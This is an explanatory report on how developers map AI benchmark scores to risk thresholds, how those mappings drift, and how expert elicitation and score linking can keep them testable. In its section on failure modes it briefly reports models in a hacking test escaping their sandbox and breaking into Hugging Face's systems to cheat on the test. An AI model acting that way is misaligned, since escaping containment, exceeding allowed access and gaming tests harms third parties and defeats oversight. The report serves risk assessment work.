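# Recalibrating the link between AI benchmark scores and risk thresholds

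## What the mapping is and how it goes out of date

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Turning a benchmark score into an estimate of risk or a risk level requires a rule, written or unwritten, called the mapping. Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, although test conditions differ from real use to varying degrees. A mapping can be wrong from the start, or it can go out of date. Re-fitting a mapping means estimating some or all of its numbers again from new evidence. Recalibration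 is the mildest form of re-fitting and leaves most of the rule in place.

Anthropic had to make a decision of this kind in September 2026 about its model Claude Mythos 5.1. The CB-1 level in its safety policy covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, which test whether a model can design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on these tasks as notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, the model scored 0.58, against a threshold of 0.221, the average score of human experts. In a further test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. It met all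 the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, well short of even the "low concern" threshold, though Anthropic doubts that this test is a meaningful proxy for designs that would work biologically. The company concluded that the model "may cross" CB-1, conceded that nobody could say so with full confidence, and applied the CB-1 safeguards anyway.

### From score to threshold

Several inferences lie between a 0.81 and a decision to apply safeguards, and each can fail separately.

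The score has to reflect an ability, but it records only how a model did on particular tasks with particular prompts, tools and computing budget. Capability elicitation means choosing the prompts, tools and budget, and sometimes training the model further, to bring out its best performance. These choices matter a good deal. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of testing practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a model with internet access and other tools performs differently on the same test from a model without them.

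The ability then has to produce uplift, the increase in a person's or group's success at a task that access to an AI model causes. Uplift depends on who the person is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes every attacker as having a ladder partly built from money, skill, materials and access, to which AI adds some of the missing rungs but not others. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. The second result gives little support for reading the first as a gain in laboratory success.

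Uplift leads to harm only if someone tries. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the extra harm from one kind of attack as

extra harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The subscript 1 marks the world with the AI model and 0 the world without it. The second bracket is therefore the baseline risk, the risk in the same situation without the model. They sum this over all kinds of attack and multiply by a factor for the way the developer releases the model: 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download, since users can then remove its safeguards. AI can change any of the three quantities. A model that made no attacker more skilful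 could still do damage by raising N.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a test of 100 hacking tasks. Based on earlier studies, it estimates that attackers succeed in 10% of their attempts on small companies when they use a model that scores 40, 20% with a model that scores 60, and 40% with one that scores 80. It draws straight lines between these points. Without a model, attackers succeed 5% of the time. They make 1,000 attempts a year either way, and each success costs the victim $1 million. If a new model scores 60, the extra harm is 1,000 × (0.20 − 0.05) × $1 million, or $150 million a year.

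Whether $150 million is too much depends on the threshold, which can be one of two kinds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and the British nuclear regulator calls a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. A capability threshold, such as CB-1, is a level of model ability that must trigger stronger safeguards, whatever the estimated risk. In the invented case, the developer has set a risk threshold of $200 million of extra harm a year. Harm reaches that level when attackers succeed in 25% of attempts, which corresponds to a cut-off score of 65 on the developer's line. The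 model scored 60, so it stays below the cut-off.

Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, because harm is what people care about, but distrust them in practice, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. They recommend defining a risk threshold, using it to help set the capability threshold, and then relying mainly on the capability threshold. This compromise seems sensible, but the difficulty of estimating risk remains in the mapping from capability to harm. A capability threshold keeps risk within the intended limit only as long as the assumed mapping holds.

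The two sorts of threshold can also give different results for the same model. OpenAI's "High" level for hacking depends on what a model can do, such as automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from end to end, whereas Google DeepMind's level depends on additional expected harm at severe scale. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach the first without reaching the second.

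### Numerical mappings and the unwritten kind

The invented developer has an explicit mapping from a benchmark score to a probability or a sum of money. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to construct real ones. It gives the example that if a model scores above some value on a benchmark, we can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The benchmark score is here a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity that analysts use as evidence about risk. Researchers have published a few such mappings, mostly for hacking.

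Company frameworks rarely contain a numerical mapping from benchmark scores to risk. Nine of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the non-profit evaluator METR, use capability thresholds, and METR names only xAI and Magic as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Developers usually try to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Experts name tasks that any model above the threshold should be able to pass, and if the model fails them, the developer concludes that it is below the threshold. In biology, the threshold is often set at the performance of human experts. The Frontier Model Forum explains that if a novice with the model does much worse than a virologist on the key technical tasks, developers can take this as evidence that an important obstacle remains. The forum also states the underlying assumption that risk becomes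 unacceptable only as abilities approach expert level, which is an unquantified mapping from performance to risk.

Failing a set of tests can rule out a risk, provided that the tasks really are necessary for the harm, but passing them doesn't establish the risk, because a model may pass every test and still lack something that no test covered. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, it had not established that the model needed them. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, so the company could no longer rule out the need. It reserved the right to loosen the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. Google likewise could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached several thresholds when it assessed the model's safety in autumn 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on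 the model's safety documents.

Once models pass the tests, a mapping of this kind is of little further use, and the decision depends on judgement. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, its higher level, which concerns novel weapons, largely because the model had weak original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. These may be excellent reasons, but they are hard for an outsider to check and even harder to compare with another company's, because developers' methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes the same problem in biological testing generally.

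### Why the right order is not enough

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about twenty of them.

Suppose the invented developer can check its mapping. Security researchers stage 200 break-ins with each of three models, which score 40, 60 and 80.

| Score | Predicted successes | Actual successes |
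|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 (10%) | 36 (18%) |
| 60 | 40 (20%) | 70 (35%) |
| 80 | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) |

The models rank in the same order by score as by danger. But the model that scores 60 adds $300 million of harm a year, which is twice the mapping's estimate of $150 million and above the $200 million limit. In the observed data, attackers reach a 25% success rate at a score of about 48, so a cut-off of 65 lets through models scoring between about 48 and 65 that should have had stronger safeguards.

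The wording makes this error easier to make, because "60% success rate" can describe both a benchmark result and an attacker's chance of success. A model that completes 60 of 100 tasks does not give an attacker a 60% chance of success. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends calling the benchmark result an "observed rate" and reserving "probability" for calibrated estimates.

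Real mappings can seldom be tested as cleanly as with 600 staged break-ins. Murray and colleagues note that there is little data on harm directly traceable to AI, and that for biological weapons the main evidence is the absence of recent attacks, which can only set an upper bound on the risk. They still see an advantage in numerical predictions, because a prediction that an AI model will "significantly" help attackers is much harder to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in yearly damage and the damage stays the same, someone can look for the mistake.

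### Five ways a mapping goes wrong

Drift is a change over time that makes a once-adequate mapping wrong. Most of the failures below are drift, though the last is a partial exception.

The ability that a given score indicates can change. If the invented developer's test questions leak into training data, a new model may score 70 with the ability that used to earn 55, and the mapping then produces a false alarm. The Frontier Model Forum warns of the opposite error, in which a model may fail a test with today's tools but pass it with later ones, so its launch-day score understates what users can eventually do. Routine test updates can also change which models are flagged. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59. The company does not think the differences are meaningful, and both models stayed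 above the cut-off of 0.221. With a cut-off of 0.57, however, the old version would have flagged only Opus 5 and the new one only Mythos 5. Safeguard scores change too. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows one released Anthropic model going from answering about 37% of harmless biology questions to 57% in early November 2026.

New models may score outside the range on which the developer fitted the mapping. The invented data stop at a score of 80. If a new model scores 95, extending the last straight line gives attackers a success rate of 55%, but the true curve might flatten out or rise to 90%, and there are no observations in that range to show which is right. The problem gets worse as a test approaches saturation and no longer distinguishes between strong models. Something similar has already happened with the virology test. A model scoring 0.58 is so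 far above the expert average that the cut-off can't be used to judge how much more dangerous it is than a model scoring 0.30.

The same ability can cause more or less harm as the world around it changes. In the invented case, if attempts triple for reasons unrelated to AI, a model with a score of 60 adds $450 million a year instead of $150 million. If companies start fixing their software faster and the attackers' success rate with the model falls to 12%, it adds $70 million. Defenders also have new tools. CSIS reports that after the intrusion described below, the AI company Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for risk models that analysts keep updating as attackers change tactics and defences improve.

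The baseline without AI also changes. Free hacking software might raise the success rate of attackers who do not use the model from 5% to 15%. A model with a score of 70, which gives attackers a 30% success rate, would then add $150 million a year instead of $250 million. It would fall below the limit even though total losses with the model had not fallen. METR quotes OpenAI's biological threshold as comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's as comparing it with a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines like these prevent a slow ratchet, in which each new model adds little to the one before but the total keeps climbing. However, they get harder to measure each year because fewer people work without AI. The baseline is uncertain even in money terms. Anterola and colleagues use a figure of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a 90% interval from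 $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Finally, the mapping may have left out a route to harm from the start. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal hacking tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A mapping in which N counts human attackers cannot represent such an event. Less dramatic omissions are probably more common, such as two models that cover each other's weaknesses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. This is only partly a case of the mapping going out of date, because the gap was there from the beginning but matters only once models become able to use the route.

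| What went wrong | What an outsider sees | Effect on the risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The score changed its meaning | The same model scores differently on a new version, on another day or with new tools; or a score jumps with no gain on related tests | Too high or too low |
| Models left the fitted range | Scores far past the cut-off or crowded near the maximum | Unknown in size and direction |
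| The world changed | Steady scores, while attacks or losses rise or fall | Too low if attackers gain, too high if defenders do |
| The baseline moved | People without the model succeed more often, or less often, than in earlier studies | Uplift too high if they have improved, too low if they have got worse |
| A route was missing | An incident that fits none of the scenarios | Too low |

The middle column suggests where to look for a cause but does not establish it. If losses rise while scores stay steady, attackers may be better organised, a route may be missing, or users may have given models tools that the original test lacked. Rerunning an old model on the current test can reveal a change in the score, and a new control group without AI can reveal a change in the baseline. Neither check would have revealed the Hugging Face intrusion in advance.

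All five are factual errors, and evidence can in principle expose them. A deliberate change to the threshold, by contrast, is a change of policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rightly lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. In the invented case, suppose the company's board halves its limit on acceptable harm to $100 million a year. The cut-off then drops from 65 to 50 on the original mapping, though nobody has learned anything new about attackers. The staged break-ins lowered the cut-off to about 48 with no change to the limit. The two edits look much the same to a reader of the company's documents, and a company that wanted to raise its limit quietly could call the change a recalibration. The record therefore has to show whether the evidence or the limit changed.

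## Building a mapping that can later be tested

How a developer builds the mapping and what it records at the time determine whether anyone can later tell a correction from a change of policy. The most detailed public examples come from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. It published a small pilot in March 2025, then a full method and models of nine kinds of cyberattack that December. The pilot and the full method both rely on expert elicitation, a structured way to get probability estimates from specialists, because data on harm traceable to AI are scarce.

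### A pilot with five hacking tasks

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) considered a criminal gang that sends targeted emails to an S&P 500 company, installs malware, spreads through the network, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. Their pilot covered only one step, developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters in a separate study had estimated the gang's chance of success at this step at 25% without AI, and the pilot was meant to find out how much a language model would raise it.

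The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, as the benchmark. Cybench lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each exercise, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers picked five tasks, with fastest times ranging from 7 minutes for a malicious script to five and a half hours for a web firewall. For each task, they asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the gang's chance of success if that task were the hardest one the model could solve. The answers give five points on a curve relating benchmark performance to the probability of success. The researchers filled the gaps between the points with a statistical method that gives less weight to those on which the experts disagreed.

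The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each task. The experts read about the task and wrote a first estimate, discussed it in one of two groups, and then revised it. Of the twenty people invited, eleven accepted, but two of those could not attend. Two more left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two people who had misread the question. The published answers for the three hardest tasks come from five experts, which is the number left if both excluded people were among the seven.

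The averages below come from the final estimates that the researchers published for each expert.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 58% | 33% | 48% |
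| Frog WAF | 330 min | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The researchers concluded that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the gang's chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to saturate Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. The expert estimates behind the second range were sharply split. For the hardest task, no expert's final estimate fell between 38% and 70%, so the overall average of 58% does not match any expert's view. The averages of the low and high groups both lie outside the published range.

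Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could solve such hard problems. Group B thought that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas writing real malware means handling many connected problems at once, and that few people know how to use a language model well for this. Members of each group had also heard one another's arguments before revising their estimates, so it is safer to treat the result as two opinions than as five independent ones. Murray and colleagues point out that more competition tasks would not resolve the disagreement, because the experts disagreed about what such tasks indicate. They recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies.

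The question was also too vague. During the workshop, experts asked how good the company's defences were, how long the gang had, how well it could use a language model, and whether the model solved the task every time or only once. Different experts seem to have assumed different answers, and nobody can now tell which assumptions lie behind which estimate. Some also felt pushed to raise their estimates simply because the tasks came in order of difficulty. A repeat of the study could fix most of these problems easily by specifying the attack in more detail and shuffling the tasks.

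### From one step to a whole attack

In their methodology paper of December 2025, Murray and colleagues extend this approach from one step to a complete attack. They choose the scenarios, divide each into measurable parts, estimate the risk without AI, select the benchmarks, ask experts how performance on them would change each part, and combine the answers. Like Anterola and colleagues, they multiply attempts, success and harm, but they split the number of attempts into two factors:

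expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Counting actors separately from their attempts matters because AI could draw new people into crime or let existing criminals work faster, and these effects require different evidence.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, which range in sophistication from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The other seven are data theft with bought passwords, theft of login details for resale, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and against large companies, and sabotage of small and of large infrastructure. The researchers chose the scenarios with the help of four cybersecurity experts, mostly because such attacks are already common. They acknowledge that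 this selection favours familiar crimes over new ones that AI might make possible.

The researchers divide the attack in each scenario into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to the next. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the model multiplies the steps' probabilities of success, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step has succeeded. Raising the probability at each of five steps from 80% to 90% raises the overall probability from 33% to 59%, and an error of ten percentage points at every step would have the same effect on the estimate. If either of two independent methods, A or B, is enough for a step, the probability of completing it is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

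The researchers estimate the baseline without AI from incident reports, case studies and crime statistics, mostly from the previous two or three years, and an outside expert reviews the figures. In a small check on one reviewer, they replaced three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario with false ones, wrote reasons to match, and warned him that some values might be false. He objected to all three, but said only that one of them, raised from 70% to 90%, felt a little high. That change cuts the attacker's chance of failure from 30% to 10%, and a reviewer without the warning might well have accepted it.

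The researchers considered about two dozen benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. They often rejected the others because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or used another AI model to mark the answers, since changing the marking model would make old scores useless for comparison. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay outsiders to find them. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to phishing. The phishing estimates therefore assume that a model's hacking ability is some guide to its ability to write a convincing email.

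Another weak point is the idea of a hardest solvable task. The method defines this as a task that the model solves more than 90% of the time, as it does all easier tasks, while mostly failing harder ones. Real models do not fit this definition neatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, but not simply the easiest 55%, so the researchers had to decide which task best represented its level. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had a language model rank its tasks in several ways, combined the rankings and asked an expert to check a sample.

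### The IDEA protocol and what it costs

SaferAI collects the estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The pilot had already followed its sequence of first estimate, discussion and revision. The discussion is mainly to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and participants do not need to agree. The organisers then combine the revised estimates mathematically.

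For each quantity, the experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and their best guess, in that order. They then say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest values. An expert might answer 20%, 60% and 35%, with 80% confidence. Experts tend to choose ranges that are too narrow, and this order is meant to reduce that tendency by making them consider the extremes before they settle on a best guess.

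The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one of the nine scenarios, in which a criminal gang attacks a small company with ransomware. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, which meant 50 best guesses per round, each with a range and reasons. To save effort, the researchers skipped any step where attackers already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

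The results suggest that some of the experts judged their own uncertainty poorly. Experts who recognise when they are less certain should give wider ranges when their estimates are further from the group's average. Murray and colleagues measured this as a correlation for each expert and found values from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. An expert far from the average may still be right. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, perhaps without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. Estimates of quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage, varied much more than estimates of probabilities.

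The researchers combine the experts' answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. The benchmark results are inputs to the network, so changing them changes the estimates that depend on them. The calculation uses Monte Carlo simulation, or repeated random sampling. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Many runs produce a distribution of losses. Because each run uses only one expert, a pessimist's answers are combined only with each other, and the spread of the distribution reflects both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty.

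In almost every scenario, the spread widens as AI ability increases. The experts had some experience of what 2025 models could do for attackers, but nobody had seen a model that saturated both benchmarks. A cut-off score near the top of the scale therefore depends on the least certain part of the mapping. The true uncertainty is probably greater than the spread shows, because the experts gave ranges for average values, and rare disasters are hard to estimate this way.

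SaferAI spent eight weeks and $10,000 on one scenario with human experts. At the same rate, covering all nine scenarios would cost $90,000 and take 72 weeks if the panels ran one after another. A new AI model does not in itself require a new panel, because the experts have already given answers for hypothetical models at five levels, and evaluators only need to find out which level the new model reaches. But the old answers may no longer hold if attackers change their methods or the benchmark becomes too easy. Leading models' scores on Cybench rose from about 20% to more than 50% during 2025.

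### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of a human panel. The model answered as five invented specialists, such as the leader of a team that stages attacks on large companies. One human expert looked through the answers for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison with people was possible, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because these differences multiply, the panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times as large as the language model's. The language model also sometimes predicted that a more capable AI model would help less than a less capable one, contrary to its instructions.

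The direction of the error varies. *Scalable Delphi* (February 2026) compared language models with the two groups of human experts in SaferAI's pilot. It reports that Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the tasks in the same order as the experts but gave higher probabilities, which differed from Group A's by an average of 12.8 percentage points. On the Unbreakable task, the language models estimated 51–61%, compared with 30–39% for the two human groups. The experts had noticed that this task took people a long time without being especially difficult, and the language models may have missed this. A developer could not correct such estimates by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

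Some of SaferAI's more surprising results may come from its use of a language model in place of experts. The best AI models of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but appeared to reduce it in espionage and in ransomware against large companies. The language model's stated reason was that unreliable AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. When a baseline range includes a small chance of very large losses, cutting off that tail lowers the average even if nothing about the attack has changed. An auditor who saw only the final figures could easily take the lower average as evidence that AI was protecting large companies.

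Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) nevertheless saw promise in language models, because few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well, and formal panels are expensive. They recommended putting the models through the same structured process as human experts. Existing contests between human and AI forecasters do not yet cover the technical questions that matter most here.

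Language models are attractive for maintaining a mapping because they are cheap enough for a developer to repeat the whole exercise every month. But the developer may later use a newer language model as the estimator. If the estimated risk then rises by half, either the world or the estimator may have changed. Running the old and new estimators on the same questions would separate the two, provided that the old one is still available and someone has kept the exact prompts.

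### One broad question or many narrow ones

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the pilot paper, doubts that all this detail improves the final estimate. He would tell cybersecurity experts everything a new AI model can do and ask them directly for the median yearly harm. He guesses that this would give better answers, particularly when the experts know much more about the model than its benchmark scores.

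Roger's main objection to the formula is that its parts affect one another. Suppose AI doubles the attackers' success rate. If nothing else changes, harm doubles. If the higher profits also attract twice as many attacks, harm quadruples. If heavy losses then drive companies to improve their defences until the success rate is back where it started, harm falls to twice the original level. A formula with fixed parts leaves out these reactions, which an expert estimating the total can take into account. Roger also distrusts agreement on narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the model themselves.

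SaferAI's researchers replied that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about, and they cited older studies in which detailed elicitation gave better results than a single overall question. A broad question also lets each expert imagine a different attack, so two people may give different answers without disagreeing. But the researchers conceded that they did not know whether the benefit remains once the separate answers are multiplied together. In SaferAI's own methodology paper, Murray and colleagues also warn that a detailed model always misses some routes that an expert would have allowed for without naming them, and that answers about separate steps may not describe a coherent attack.

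Nobody in this exchange could point to a direct comparison of the two approaches on AI risk. Roger's argument about the total seems strong for cybercrime, where attackers and defenders constantly react to each other. But the detailed version is more useful to someone who has to maintain a mapping, even if its total is no better. Suppose an expert predicts losses of $300 million and the real figure is $600 million. With only that prediction, a developer can't tell whether attacks became more frequent, more successful or more damaging. Separate predictions for each would help locate the error. A developer can also ask the same panel for both kinds of estimate, and a large gap between the two totals would suggest that the formula omits something important. SaferAI hopes to check its detailed estimates against broad ones in this way, but has so far lacked the experts' time and the money to pay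 for it.

### What to write down

Anyone testing the mapping later will need more than the final curve, starting with the exact version of the benchmark. This includes the tasks used, their order of difficulty and the marking rules. In SaferAI's method, a model's level is the hardest task it can solve, so re-ranking the tasks can change the estimated risk even if the model and its answers stay the same.

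The record also has to describe how the model's capabilities were elicited, because this can change its score a lot. In Cybench's original study, most models solved some tasks that had taken the fastest humans less than 11 minutes, and none solved a task that had taken longer. The UK's AI Security Institute later used its own supporting software to test several models, including some from the original study, and all of them reliably solved most tasks up to 32 minutes. A developer that builds its mapping with the first set-up and tests new models with the second may conclude that a model is more dangerous when it only had better tools.

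Developers also need to record their assumptions about attackers and defences. In SaferAI's nine models, attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities, without safeguards, and defences do not improve in response. If safeguards later block half of the attackers, a lower rate of AI-assisted crime would not prove the original estimates wrong. A developer that has recorded the assumption of full access can add the chance of obtaining access as another factor without changing the rest of the mapping.

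Each expert's estimates should be kept separate, with the reasons and the names or codes of anyone excluded. The pilot's published table shows the two camps behind the average and allows a fair test later. If an uplift study found a success rate of 40% with a model that could solve the hardest task, the average of 58% would look badly wrong, but Group B's view would look about right.

Finally, the builders should predict things that someone will observe fairly soon. Total yearly harm is a poor test because it is known late and has many causes. SaferAI wants to publish predictions before uplift studies begin, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. It also looks for changes that security companies would notice in their data. One of its models predicts that when AI saturates BountyBench, each ransomware gang will launch substantially more attacks that both lock and steal the victim's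 data. But AI models and criminal methods change at the same time, so a rise in attacks is hard to attribute to a particular level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues suggest recording the best closed and the best freely downloadable models at each date, since criminals can use them differently. Each prediction also needs a deadline and a stated result that would count against it.

### The invented developer starts again

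The hypothetical developer can now replace the straight lines in its first mapping with a better curve. It considers only one kind of attack, which succeeds 25% of the time without AI, so the figures from the earlier example no longer apply.

The new mapping uses log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 25% chance means odds of one to three. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of this ratio, which is about −1.10. A straight line drawn through percentages can eventually predict a success rate above 100%, but a straight line drawn through log-odds cannot. The developer's mapping is

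log-odds of success = −1.10 + 0.5C

where C is the AI model's ability on the benchmark scale and C = 0 means no help from AI.

The slope of 0.5 comes from a panel of five experts. The developer asked them how often attackers would succeed with a model at C = 2, and they answered 35%, 40%, 48%, 55% and 60%. Converted to log-odds, these answers average −0.10, which is 1.00 above the baseline. Dividing that difference by two units of C gives 0.5 per unit, so each extra unit of ability multiplies the attackers' odds of success by about 1.65.

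| Ability (C) | Log-odds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.10 | 25% |
| 1 | −0.60 | 35% |
| 2 | −0.10 | 48% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 60% |

The developer assumes that the number of attempts and the damage per success stay the same, so its limit on harm becomes a limit on the success rate, which it sets at 40%. The log-odds of 40% are about −0.405, and the cut-off score follows from the formula:

C = (−0.405 + 1.10) / 0.5 = 1.39

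A model that scores 1.39 or more needs stronger safeguards. The panel's answers can't support two decimal places of precision. The cut-off would be 2.89 if the developer had relied only on its most sceptical expert, who answered 35%, and 0.92 if it had relied only on the most worried one. The experts also answered for only one level of ability, so the straight line from C = 0 to C = 2 and beyond is an assumption.

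The developer files the following record with the mapping.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version 1, 100 tasks, with the difficulty ranking and marking rules attached |
| Capability elicitation | Internet access, standard hacking tools, ten attempts per task |
| Attackers | Small criminal gangs with full access to the model and one month for each attack |
| Defences | Small companies with ordinary antivirus software and nobody on duty at night |
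| Estimates at C = 2 | 35%, 40%, 48%, 55% and 60%, each with a range and written reasons |
| Shape of the curve | Straight line in log-odds, assumed |
| Prediction | With a model at C = 1, about 71 of 200 staged attacks will succeed |

Even if the mapping is exactly right, the number of successes will vary by chance, usually between about 58 and 84. A result of 100 would be strong evidence that the mapping, or one of the recorded conditions, was wrong.

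## Keeping scores comparable when tests saturate or change

The hypothetical developer's cut-off of 1.39 applies only to version 1 of its benchmark, run with the tools and marking rules in its record. Suppose leading models come to solve nearly all of the 100 tasks, and the developer writes a harder version 2. Every model will score lower on the new version, although none has become less dangerous. Unless the developer can convert scores from one version to the other, it can't tell whether the next model has reached the cut-off. Changing the tools, the marking or the statistics causes the same problem, which is harder to notice when the tasks stay the same.

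### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A percentage score depends both on how able the model is and on how hard the tasks are. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, separates the two. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model of ability C solves a task of difficulty D is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

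where the slope a sets how quickly success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above it 88%. With a slope of 2, one unit is enough for 88%. In log-odds the formula is simply a(C − D), a straight line like the developer's mapping. But this line gives a model's chance of solving a test task, whereas the mapping gives an attacker's chance of breaking into a company.

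To use the formula, an analyst collects the results of many models on many tasks. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the passes and failures. Because the estimates account for task difficulty, a model that solves 40% of a hard set can get a higher ability estimate than one that solves 60% of an easy set.

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. So does doubling every ability and difficulty and halving the slopes. The zero and the unit of the scale are therefore arbitrary, and the analyst has to choose them. Fitting each version of a test separately will usually put the zero in different places.

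### Linking version 1 to version 2

Linking converts scores from one scale to the other. It requires either models that have taken both tests or tasks that appear in both.

The developer runs three models on both versions, with the same tools and the same number of attempts.

| Model | Version 1 scale | Version 2 scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
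| C | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |

The gaps between the models are the same on both scales, so the units match and only the zero has moved. The cut-off of 1.39 on the old scale becomes 1.39 − 0.8 = 0.59 on the new one. The mapping becomes log-odds of success = −0.70 + 0.5C, which still gives a 40% success rate at the cut-off. The developer decides to keep the old scale in all its later work, so it adds 0.8 to every result from version 2 and leaves its cut-off at 1.39.

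If the three models had instead scored 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4 on the new scale, the gaps between them would have doubled, and subtracting a constant would have given the wrong cut-off. The correct conversion would be new = 2 × old − 1.6, which puts the cut-off at 1.18.

Real differences would vary more from model to model. Even if each model solved about half of 100 tasks on each version, which gives the most precise estimates, chance alone would leave the average shift uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction. The converted cut-off could then lie between about 0.3 and 0.9. Testing more models on both versions would narrow this range.

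The developer could also carry some tasks, called anchors, over from version 1 to version 2 and compare their estimated difficulties in the two fits. With anchors, the developer doesn't need to keep old models running, which can be impossible once a company withdraws a model, but the answers to anchor tasks can leak.

### Checking the anchors

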